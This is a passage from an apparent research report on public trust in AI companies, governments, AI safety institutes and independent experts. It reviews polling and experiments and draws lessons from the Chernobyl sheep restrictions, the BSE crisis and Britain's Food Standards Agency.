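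This has some indirect support. Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle (2005), in *Perception of risk*, found strong evidence that people's general trust and general confidence affect how they see new technologies. Mayer and colleagues similarly expected a person's general readiness to trust to matter most when they have no information about the other party.

An institute might share a citizen's values exactly and still run bad tests, so shared values are a poor substitute for a track record. Moving from trust based on values to confidence based on a track record is slow because, as Slovic explained, a safety body's successes usually produce no visible event.

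The effect of trust on people's fear of a technology seems to vary. *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* describes an analysis of earlier studies in which the strength of the link between trust and perceived risk depended mainly on how morally important people found the issue and how much they thought they knew about it. A correlation found for mobile-phone masts therefore can't be assumed to hold for AI.

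### Relying on a body while doubting it

In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) found that British attitudes to government regulation of five risks varied along two dimensions. The first was a general dimension formed by most of the questions, which covered a wide range of qualities that bear on trust. The second was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies. These attitudes therefore didn't fit on the single scale, from full acceptance to distrust, that researchers often use for trust.

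This complicates the three-part list of ability, benevolence and integrity. The three qualities differ, but people who answer a questionnaire about a distant government may not rate them separately. They may answer every question based on a general good or bad impression of the government.

It also means that a person can score high on both general trust and scepticism. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Reliance and scepticism in risk managing institutions*, call this combination "critical trust". Someone with critical trust might eat food the regulator has approved and still suspect that ministers listen too much to the food industry. They rely on the regulator, but want to see its reasons and would notice if it stopped doing its job.

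Critical trust may help explain how regulation keeps working in countries where polls show little trust in government. A large survey by the pollster MORI for the University of East Anglia found that only about a third of Britons trusted the government even "a little" to tell the truth about climate change (32%), radioactive waste (35%) or genetically modified food (31%), according to MrWeb's *Trust in the Government Low in UK* (2003). The figures don't show how many of the doubters relied on government regulators anyway.

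Several researchers have questioned whether low trust is a problem. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, describes a public that is increasingly sceptical of official experts rather than deferential to them. One result is more public engagement. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, object to the habit of treating public trust as scarce and as something researchers should help restore. O'Neill would agree that more trust is the wrong target. But critical trust isn't the same as calibrated trust, because a person who is equally sceptical of every institution still can't tell the good ones from the bad.

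### What holds up across 124 studies

The broadest recent check on these ideas is *Public Trust in Science* (Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos, 2026), a review of 124 studies found in searches up to October 2024. Half the studies came from the United States, and most of the rest from Europe. Eighty were surveys and only 25 were experiments, so most of the findings are correlations. The review sorts findings without pooling them statistically, so it can show where studies agree but not how large an effect is overall.

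The most consistent finding is that people's existing beliefs influence their trust. Thirty-two studies, 21 of them in the United States, linked right-wing, conservative or populist views to lower trust in science, usually with small to modest effects. Eleven more found that people trust findings that fit their values or existing opinions on the subject. For example, people who liked corporations were more willing to trust the science of genetically modified crops, and those who liked government were more willing to trust climate science. These results support Poortinga and Pidgeon's account of how people filter news. They also suggest that opinions about AI companies and government institutes may partly reflect opinions about business and government in general.

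There is also good evidence that perceived motives affect trust. In one study, people considered scientists at private companies just as expert as those at public universities, but less benevolent and less trustworthy, which fits Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability and benevolence. In another, a speaker making the same arguments received lower ratings when researchers introduced him as a lobbyist instead of a scientist. (The review prints identical effect sizes for this comparison and for one between aggressive and neutral language, so those numbers are best ignored.) During the pandemic, people who saw scientists as close to politicians trusted them less.

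Admitting one's own failings is also associated with greater trust, in line with Eiser and White's results. People rated scientists who disclosed a flaw in their work higher on integrity (a correlation of 0.47), benevolence (0.33) and, slightly, expertise (0.19). Three studies all found that people place more trust in open science, where researchers make their data and methods available for others to check.

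Other popular advice has much weaker support. Fourteen studies found more trust among better-educated people, but six contradicted this. Three studies found that trust fell when experts admitted uncertainty, and three found that it rose, particularly when the original researchers admitted it. Iordanou and colleagues add that researchers have not yet replicated many of the findings, and that few studies examine how the audience, the message and the source affect one another.

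People sometimes trust a source for reasons that have little to do with whether it is trustworthy. In one study, people trusted scientists more when they heard that the scientists agreed, although agreement is good evidence only if the scientists reached their views independently. In another, even people who misread the statistics found claims more trustworthy when they included numbers. A company that says its new safeguard blocks over 99% of attacks may therefore gain some trust from the figure alone, even if readers don't know which attacks the company counted.

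## What surveys find about AI companies, governments and experts

Most Americans tell pollsters that they don't trust the people and companies building advanced AI. The share who do trust them was 15%, 24% and 33% in three recent polls, and it depends heavily on the question asked.

In by far the largest survey, YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the findings in June as *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 19% trusted state and local government, 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies, and 43% trusted independent experts.

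Anthropic paid for this survey. The 15% figure shows a low public opinion of AI companies, and a finding that goes against the source's interest deserves more belief, as with the conflicted evaluator's warnings. The survey also found that 71% of Americans want the government involved in developing and regulating AI. This result suits Anthropic better, since the same announcement promoted the company's own proposal for mandatory independent testing. The policy findings therefore need support from pollsters with less at stake.

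Quinnipiac University ran its poll of American adults with its schools of computing and business. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 24% had a lot of trust (3%) or some trust (21%) in the leaders of AI companies, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all.

In November 2026, 33% of American adults said they had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, according to the Pew Research Center (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). A larger share had confidence in every other group Pew asked about.

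### Why the figures differ

| Poll | Date | Whom people might trust | To do what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | AI companies | Make decisions about AI | 15% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | No particular task | 24% |
| Ludwig (Pew) | November 2026 | Tech leaders | Act in the public's best interests | 33% |

All three figures can be right because the pollsters asked different questions. Pew's "tech leaders" could include the head of a firm that makes phones or runs a shopping site. Someone who admires that firm but dislikes the chatbot makers might express confidence to Pew and distrust to the other two pollsters.

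The tasks also differ. Confidence that leaders will act in the public's interest is mostly a judgment about their motives. Trusting companies to make decisions about AI requires more, since a person can think well of a company and still want someone else to decide. This may be the main reason the 15% figure is so low, although nobody has tested that by asking the same people both questions.

Other questions are broader or narrower still. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) left Americans to decide which qualities to rate. In September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked Britons about competence, specifically whether AI companies could control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. The British question is closer to what O'Neill recommends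 because it concerns one thing that a company either can or can't do.

Pollsters also have to decide which answers count as trust. With the same responses, Quinnipiac's headline figure would have been 3% if it had counted only "a lot" and 53% if it had counted everyone who reported any trust.

Anthropic's totals generally include people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, which can also lower its percentages. If a quarter of its respondents had no view of AI companies, the 15% would be 20% of those who did. Excluding people without an answer would hardly change Quinnipiac's figure, because only about 2% of its respondents gave no answer about company leaders.

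The three polls used different questions, so they can't be read as a trend. Trust appears to more than double within a year, but the differences between the results reflect changes in the question. Measuring a trend requires asking similar samples the same question each time.

### How trust has changed

For four years, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27% trust them "a lot" or "some". The figure had risen gradually for two years to 31% in 2025, and 27% is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. The fall was much steeper among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

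The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications, so it only roughly measures trust in AI developers. Morning Consult, a commercial pollster that sells brand-tracking data, measures trust in the AI industry itself. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that this trust peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while people's reported use of AI kept rising. AI was the tenth most distrusted of the 198 business categories that Morning Consult tracks, after an adjustment for how well people knew each one.

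Both series suggest a modest decline from a low starting point. Some companies' conduct may have contributed, but neither series can isolate the effect of a single event.

The public was already wary of AI developers before most people had used a chatbot. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, and found only low to moderate trust in the organisations that might develop or manage AI. Respondents trusted university researchers and the US military most. The questions differed from those in recent surveys, so the results can't show how trust has changed since.

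### Governments, experts and the wish for rules

In Anthropic's survey, 20% of Americans trusted the government to make decisions about AI, only slightly more than the 15% who trusted the companies. Yet 71% wanted the government involved, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Other polls also show high demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

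People can want a government to act without trusting it much. This resembles the "critical trust" that Pidgeon and colleagues described, in which people rely on a regulator and keep an eye on it. Someone may also think poorly of the government and still prefer it to unsupervised companies. In Britain, similarly, *UK AI Compass* reports that 80% of the public don't trust the government to manage AI and 85% want stronger government action. The website argues against the way things are going, so its figures deserve some caution.

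The public most favors experts who are independent of both AI companies and government. In a Gallup survey, 72% of Americans said that independent experts should conduct safety tests of AI systems before release, and 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. For writing those rules, 54% chose the government, 53% wanted companies to write a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

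The word "independent" probably affects these results a lot, because it leads respondents to imagine an expert with no ties to the industry. Few real evaluators fit that description perfectly. Trust might be lower if pollsters described an auditor that the AI company chose and paid. Even in the ideal case, only 43% of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts.

Support for independent oversight also looks weaker when people have to set priorities. Anthropic asked respondents to pick the three measures that would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Holding companies legally liable for harm came top with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, and slowing development for safety got 27%. The 29% is compatible with the 86% support for independent standards, but it is a better measure of how strongly people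 want a watchdog, because respondents had to choose it over other measures.

### How party loyalty affects trust

Americans of both main parties want rules for AI. *AI Topline* (2026), based on a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, concluded that AI itself was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

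The partisan split over AI companies has grown. Axios (2026) reported that in an annual ranking of 100 well-known brands, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. Anthropic ranked 15th, and firms with smaller partisan gaps generally had better scores. Reputation covers more than honesty about danger, but the ranking shows that people regard individual AI firms quite differently, and a survey question about "AI companies" in general averages over those differences.

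Trust in government has changed even more. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans how much they trust information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with at least a moderate amount of trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The overall share was 44%.

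CAISSI belongs to a federal agency, so if people treat it like the rest of the government, many will change their minds about its reports whenever the presidency changes parties, even if its staff run the same tests in the same way. Trust in CAISSI might be steadier, because AP-NORC asked about federal agencies as a whole and people may make an exception for a technical body. But swings of 23 and 31 points in two years are unlikely to reflect careful reassessments of how well the agencies did their work.

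### Britain and other countries

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, though tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five aren't fans of the AI giants. That figure measures liking, and someone can dislike a company without doubting what it says about its products.

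*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 40% of more than 2,000 adults surveyed trusted the British public sector to use AI responsibly. This is almost the same as the 39% of people in Britain who trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in a 2025 Ipsos survey, although using AI in a hospital or benefits office is different from overseeing the companies that build it.

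The most rigorous British sample comes from a November 2024 survey by the research organisation NatCen for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that the survey used a probability-based panel, which recruits people by random selection. Many online panels instead consist of people who signed up, who may be unusually comfortable with technology. Say (2025), in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*, reported that 72% of the 3,513 respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In 2022 the figure was 62%.

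Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data about AI, compares Britain's 39% with results from other countries in the Ipsos survey. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

| Country | Share who trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| United States | 31% |
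| Japan | 32% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| France | 42% |
| Germany | 49% |
| All 30 countries | 54% |
| India | 65% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Singapore | 81% |

The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, came last. Singaporeans may report more trust in their government because it regulates well, because they are more optimistic about AI, or because they are more guarded when a stranger asks about the authorities, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Online sampling is another problem. Stanford HAI noted that Nigerian respondents to a different international survey were disproportionately urban and well educated.

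Question wording matters here too. In a Pew survey from the spring of 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The share who trusted it was 13 points higher than in the Ipsos survey from about the same time. Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly" rather than "effectively", so some Americans may have thought their government capable of regulating AI but doubted its motives. The surveys also used different samples and answer formats, either of which could explain part of the gap.

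In Pew's survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These ratings may partly reflect general opinions of the three powers. They are still a problem for CAISI, the American testing body, because most people who use the models it tests live in other countries.

### Trust in the safety institutes is largely unmeasured

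None of these polls names CAISSI or Britain's AI Security Institute, and polls that do are hard to find. Academic research has a similar gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published since 2011. Of these, 99 were on AI in general, 29 on security, 26 on healthcare and 17 on ethics and governance, with smaller numbers on subjects such as art and driverless cars. Safety institutes and outside evaluators are not among the topics listed. The search for studies took place in early 2025, when the British institute was little more than a year old, so researchers had had little time to study it.

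Surveys on related questions suggest very different levels of trust in CAISSI. In Anthropic's survey, 20% of Americans trusted the federal government, which CAISSI is part of, to make decisions about AI, and 43% trusted independent experts. CAISSI's staff include technical experts, but they are not independent of the government. CAISSI mostly produces information and doesn't decide which models companies may release, and AP-NORC found that 44% of Americans have at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Nobody knows whether people asked about CAISSI would think of it as part of the government, a group of experts or a source of information.

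Many people would probably have nothing in mind when asked about CAISSI. People often give pollsters an opinion about organisations they have never heard of, so a useful survey would first have to measure awareness. It could then describe CAISSI as a government agency to a random half of the sample and as a team of technical specialists to the other half. The difference in trust between the two halves would show how much the description matters. It would also test the idea from Siegrist and colleagues' model that people judge a new body by signs of whose side it is on.

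### Choosing between ways of regulating AI

When survey questions ask about one policy at a time, people can approve of every policy. Conjoint experiments avoid this by making people choose between packages of policies. If a letting agent asks tenants whether they would like a low rent, a big kitchen and a short journey to work, they will say yes to all three. If he asks them to choose one flat from each of several imaginary pairs, varying the rent, kitchen and journey at random, their choices show how much of one feature they would give up for another. Because the features vary at random, if tenants choose flats with big kitchens more often than flats with small ones, the difference must be due to the kitchens or to chance.

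Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this design to study preferences about AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

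- the purpose was to protect people's safety or to promote innovation;
- the authors of the rules were government authorities or technology firms;
- the rules applied at national or international level.

Purpose had the largest effect. People chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation, a difference of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents had to choose on other grounds. When the purposes differed, they chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time.

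Who wrote the rules mattered much less. Government authorship raised a proposal's chances of being chosen by about 3 percentage points, and when respondents compared a government's proposal with one from firms, they chose the government's about 53% of the time. So the public prefers governments to companies, but far less strongly than the polls about company leaders might suggest.

The results also varied by country.

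| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
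| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high confidence in technology companies still slightly preferred to have government, rather than the companies, write the rules, though their preference was weaker than other people's. This fits the suggestion that someone can think well of a company and still want somebody else to decide. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison and made several others like it, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

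In another unplanned analysis, neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government predicted how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it agreed more strongly. This suggests that greater trust in a company would not reduce the demand for regulation.

Respondents don't seem to have started the study with a firm preference for government authorship. Compared with the first group of proposals they saw, they favoured it by about 4 points more in the second group and about 3 points more in the third. The average over all three groups was only about 3 points, so the preference in the first must have been less than 1 point. Respondents may have formed a view as they went along, or they may have got tired and fallen back on a simple rule. Their preference for safety showed no such pattern.

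Respondents also favored the first proposal in each pair, choosing it 55.8% of the time, a bias nearly as large as the effect of aiming at safety. This suggests that many choices were casual, but it doesn't distort the comparisons, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. When Lundgren and Tallberg left them out, the results stayed much the same, with slightly stronger preferences.

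The experiment also did not let respondents choose independent experts, the option that does best in polls. They could choose only governments or firms to write the rules, and they had no say over who should test the models. A similar experiment could vary who tests a model, who pays the tester and whether the tester has staff from the company. Its results would apply more directly to the institutes and auditors described earlier.

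### Whether trust in institutions carries over to AI

Governments may hope that trust in public institutions will make people more willing to accept AI, and there is some support for this in Britain. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement about a survey of 3,727 adults, quotes the political scientist Helen Margetts, who saw a strong link between enthusiasm for AI and trust in public bodies to oversee it. But this is a correlation, and liking AI could instead lead people to view its regulators more favourably.

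In October 2026, Flanders and Nungsari analyzed answers that 40,960 people in 24 countries had given to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs. Their analysis shows which attitudes go together but not what causes them, because it is not an experiment. Among respondents who said AI was either good or bad for humanity, 57% said good.

Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways trust in institutions might affect attitudes to AI. People who trust institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to manage it safely, while people who think their officials are corrupt may welcome it as a less corrupt replacement. If both happen, the two effects will partly cancel out in a population average. The survey didn't ask whether anyone wanted AI to replace an institution, so it can't show how common either reaction is.

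The belief that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI, and it ranked among the leading predictors in every country. Trust in institutions was a far less consistent predictor. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents by their values into 11 groups. In some groups, people who thought their institutions competent and honest were more favourable to AI, but in others there was no clear link. After they controlled for other factors, unusually high confidence in the government sometimes went with a less favourable view. Most of these differences between groups did not reappear when they sorted people in other ways.

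A government therefore can't count on its popularity to make people comfortable with AI. The World Values Survey didn't measure whether people who trust their government would believe its safety institute.

### How informed, stable and consequential these opinions are

Many respondents know little about the subject. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, in which respondents had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared result of AI. Only 23% got all three right. About 12% of the people in Flanders and Nungsari's data said they had never heard of AI. Stanford HAI reported that more than a third of respondents in an American survey chose "not sure" when asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough.

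A person can have good reasons to distrust AI companies without knowing much about AI. She may think, as Goldman would allow, that a company selling a product has a motive to play down the product's risks. But a poll records her answer the same way it records the answer of someone who dislikes the company's chief executive or has confused the company with another one, so the percentages can't show how much of the distrust is calibrated.

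Opinions can also shift quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so some of that swing may be noise. Despite the apparent warming, 64% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast in another October poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

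People's use of AI often differs from what their answers to pollsters would suggest. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons use it every week despite their worries about privacy and trust. Some people do act on their doubts. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that a large minority were cutting back, and that many respondents held both positive and negative opinions of AI. Neither using AI nor limiting its use shows whether people believe a company's claims about catastrophic risk.

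Political action on AI requires people to care about it more than about other issues. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) raised the possibility that distrust of AI leaders would affect the American elections in November. People in Britain have many other concerns. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked adults in June about the important issues facing the country, 88% named the cost of living, 78% the health service and 70% the economy. A government could ignore a large majority in favour of independent AI testing and lose few votes if those voters care mainly about the cost of living.

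## What earlier technology controversies show

Polls about AI record opinions of companies and institutes whose reassurances have seldom been tested in a way the public could follow. With some older technologies, experts said that something was safe, people relied on their advice, and years later anyone could see how good that advice had been.

Four of these episodes ended badly, for different reasons. Government scientists in Britain overstated what they knew about radioactive sheep. A British ministry was responsible for the interests of both farmers and consumers during the mad cow disease epidemic. The American aviation authority relied on the company that built a new airliner to do much of the checking. Cigarette manufacturers presented research they controlled as independent.

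### Sheep farmers in Cumbria after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Wynne used in-depth interviews with hill farmers to reconstruct what happened next. The farmers depend on selling lambs each year in late summer and autumn.

Scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently said the ban would last about three weeks. The farmers could cope with that, since hardly any hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. When the three weeks were up, the government extended the ban indefinitely. It then covered more than 4,000 British farms, about 500 of them in Cumbria. Officials cut the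 Cumbrian area to 150 farms within three months, but those farms were still restricted when Wynne published his account in 1992. The last British restrictions ended only in 2012.

The forecasts failed because the scientists had based their model on alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. A lamb grazing there would eat the contamination once and then be clear of it. The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil to the grass to the lambs and back into the soil. The scientists took about two years to work this out.

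The mistake cost the hill farmers money. They could sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them cheaply, waited for the caesium to clear and sold them at a large profit. Scientists advised the hill farmers to delay selling because caesium levels would soon fall. Those who took the advice ran short of grass and then lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the set period.

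The scientists also ignored things that the farmers knew. To test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, they spread it on fenced plots and tested the sheep inside. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also suggested keeping lambs longer on the less contaminated valley pastures, but valley grass is scarce on a hill farm, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days".

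By then many farmers also doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The contaminated area lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same hills. Scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart by comparing two forms of caesium that decay at different speeds. The ratio should be about ten to one in material from Sellafield and two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. When Wynne asked farmers why they didn't accept this, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. He at first thought they hadn't answered his question, then realised they meant that the authorities had misled them about the fire, so they saw no reason to believe the authorities now.

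Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from nuclear weapons tests, the 1957 fire and other sources. The farmers were right to doubt the official account, but those who blamed Sellafield for all of the caesium were also wrong.

The farmers had relied on the scientists' track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. It was a weaker guide here than it seemed, because the forecasts depended on soil chemistry while the claim about Sellafield depended on measuring isotopes, and a laboratory can be bad at one and good at the other. But the scientists had made every claim with the same certainty and hadn't admitted their earlier mistakes, so a farmer couldn't tell from their manner which claims were sound. A farmers' union representative said there might be hope for the future when a scientist says he doesn't know.

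Wynne concluded more broadly that trust and credibility come from people's social relationships and sense of who they are. He noticed that the farmers held two contradictory theories, that the scientists had known all along the caesium would last and that the scientists were too arrogant to see how little they knew. In his view, both expressed a threat to the farmers' identity as specialists. Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans re-examined the case and worried that if such arguments leave nothing to separate experts from the public, there is no ground for limiting who takes part in technical decisions. Under their approach, the farmers deserved a hearing about sheep because they were experts on sheep, but this expertise gave them no special standing on isotopes. Wynne (2008) replied that these and other critics had misunderstood him, and asked whether such disputes were about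 expertise or about people's concerns and what the issue meant to them.

Wynne interviewed the farmers after the ban, so any claim that they lost trust in Sellafield depends on their recollection of what they thought of it before. Most of them had stayed out of a 1977 public inquiry into the plant's expansion. Wynne argues that Chernobyl led them to voice doubts they had long kept private, but the ban may also have changed how they remembered the past.

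The error about the soil has a fairly close parallel in AI, where a company may test a model in one setting and release it into another. But the error was easier to detect in Cumbria, where everyone could see that three weeks had passed and that the Geiger counters still showed too much caesium. Few claims about AI safety include a date and a number to check them against.

### BSE and a ministry with two jobs

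In late 1986 the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, whose scientists had been among those reassuring the Cumbrian farmers, identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). In July 1988 the government banned feeding cattle meal made from the remains of other ruminants, which was thought to spread the disease. The epidemic in cattle peaked at the end of 1992.

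The public wanted to know whether people could catch BSE, or mad cow disease, from beef. In 1989 a scientific working party judged the risk remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the first point far more than the second. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament of a probable link between BSE and a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

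A public inquiry into BSE ("mad cow disease"), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the British government had not lied about the risk to humans. Officials believed what they said, but were so worried about an alarmist over-reaction that they mounted a "campaign of reassurance", which the inquiry called a mistake. When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans, people felt betrayed.

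The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. The government had banned the riskiest cattle offal from human food in 1989 as a precaution, but according to the inquiry, it didn't explain the possible danger to the people who had to enforce the ban. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule is only for show has less reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord.

Critics blamed the ministry's dual mandate to promote an industry and protect the public from it. *Influences on Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks* (McDonald and Langford, 1998) describes the government's January 1998 plan for a new food agency, which listed three problems, starting with this conflict of interest, followed by fragmented responsibility and uneven enforcement. Yet the Phillips inquiry found that the ministry had not made a policy of favouring farmers at consumers' expense.

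Both can be right, because a dual mandate damages trust even when officials resist the pressure to favour industry. When a ministry that also promotes beef says beef is safe, outsiders can't tell whether the statement reflects the evidence or the industry's interests. The American government's AI testing centre has a milder version of this problem, since it tests models and also advocates abroad for the companies that make them. The comparison is limited, because the ministry made and enforced rules and the centre does neither.

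Almost nobody had measured trust just before the March 1996 announcement. In *How now, mad‐cow?*, Smith happened to be surveying meat consumers in Central Scotland when the news broke, and re-surveyed 50 of them within three days. Their trust in sources of information had fallen. This small regional survey can't show how far trust fell nationally or how long the fall lasted.

In February 1999, most people still did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, according to a MORI poll for the Cabinet Office reported in Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999). Yet 86% of people in the poll had confidence in the food they ate. People who thought ministers would mislead them about beef kept shopping much as before, a mixture of reliance and suspicion that Pidgeon and colleagues called critical trust.

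### Whether the Food Standards Agency restored trust

The government opened the Food Standards Agency in April 2000 and moved most of the ministry's food safety work into it. The agency works at arm's length from ministers and answers to Parliament through the health ministers, so it has no duty to promote farming. Krebs (2005), its first chairman, described two other changes: the board made all its food policy decisions in public meetings, usually before 50 to 100 observers, and the agency openly discussed uncertain risks, such as the possibility that BSE had infected sheep.

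In March 1998, before Britain had a food standards agency, McDonald and Langford gave a questionnaire to 200 law students at the University of East Anglia, and 105 completed it. Only 33% would trust the government and its agencies to make decisions about food safety, but 94% would trust an independent food standards agency. Law students are an unusual group, and those who replied may have felt more strongly than the rest. Still, the result shows that people can trust a body described as independent far more than the government, even before they have seen it work.

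The real Food Standards Agency did well, though not that well. A minister's answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, includes an early figure. Later figures come from the agency's *Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), its *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, written by the pollster Ipsos, and its *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026).

| Date | Whom the figure covers | Share who trusted the agency | Source |
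|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | People who had heard of the agency | About 80% | Hansard |
| 2006–07 | Consumers in the agency's annual survey | 61%, up 17 points in five years | Food Standards Agency |
| Late 2022 | Adults in a new survey, begun in 2020 | 78% | Food Standards Agency |
| Mid-2023 | Adults in the same new survey | 69% | Food Standards Agency |
| June 2026 | People with some knowledge of the agency | 63% | Food Standards Agency |

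The Food Standards Agency warns that results from the survey begun in 2020 can't be compared with those from its predecessors, so the table doesn't show a continuous history of the agency's reputation. The two earliest figures are also inconsistent. A rise of 17 points to 61% implies a starting point of 44%, at about the time when the minister reported 80%. Part of the difference arises because the 80% leaves out people who had never heard of the agency. Only 71% had heard of it, and 80% of 71% is 57% of everyone. The remaining 13 points probably reflect a different question or a different way of counting answers.

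The rise of 17 points is the best evidence that trust grew, even though the agency ran the survey and had a strong interest in publicising the result. Comparisons between countries also support this. Krebs cited a 2003 Norwegian study in which Britain, where BSE began, had the highest public confidence in food safety of six European Union countries.

This doesn't establish that taking food safety away from the farming ministry caused trust to recover. According to Bryson Purdon Social Research, which reviewed the agency's polling, the first readings on trust date from 2000, so there are none from before the reform. Asking the same question about the old ministry in 1995 and 1999 would have shown how far trust fell and whether it had begun to recover on its own.

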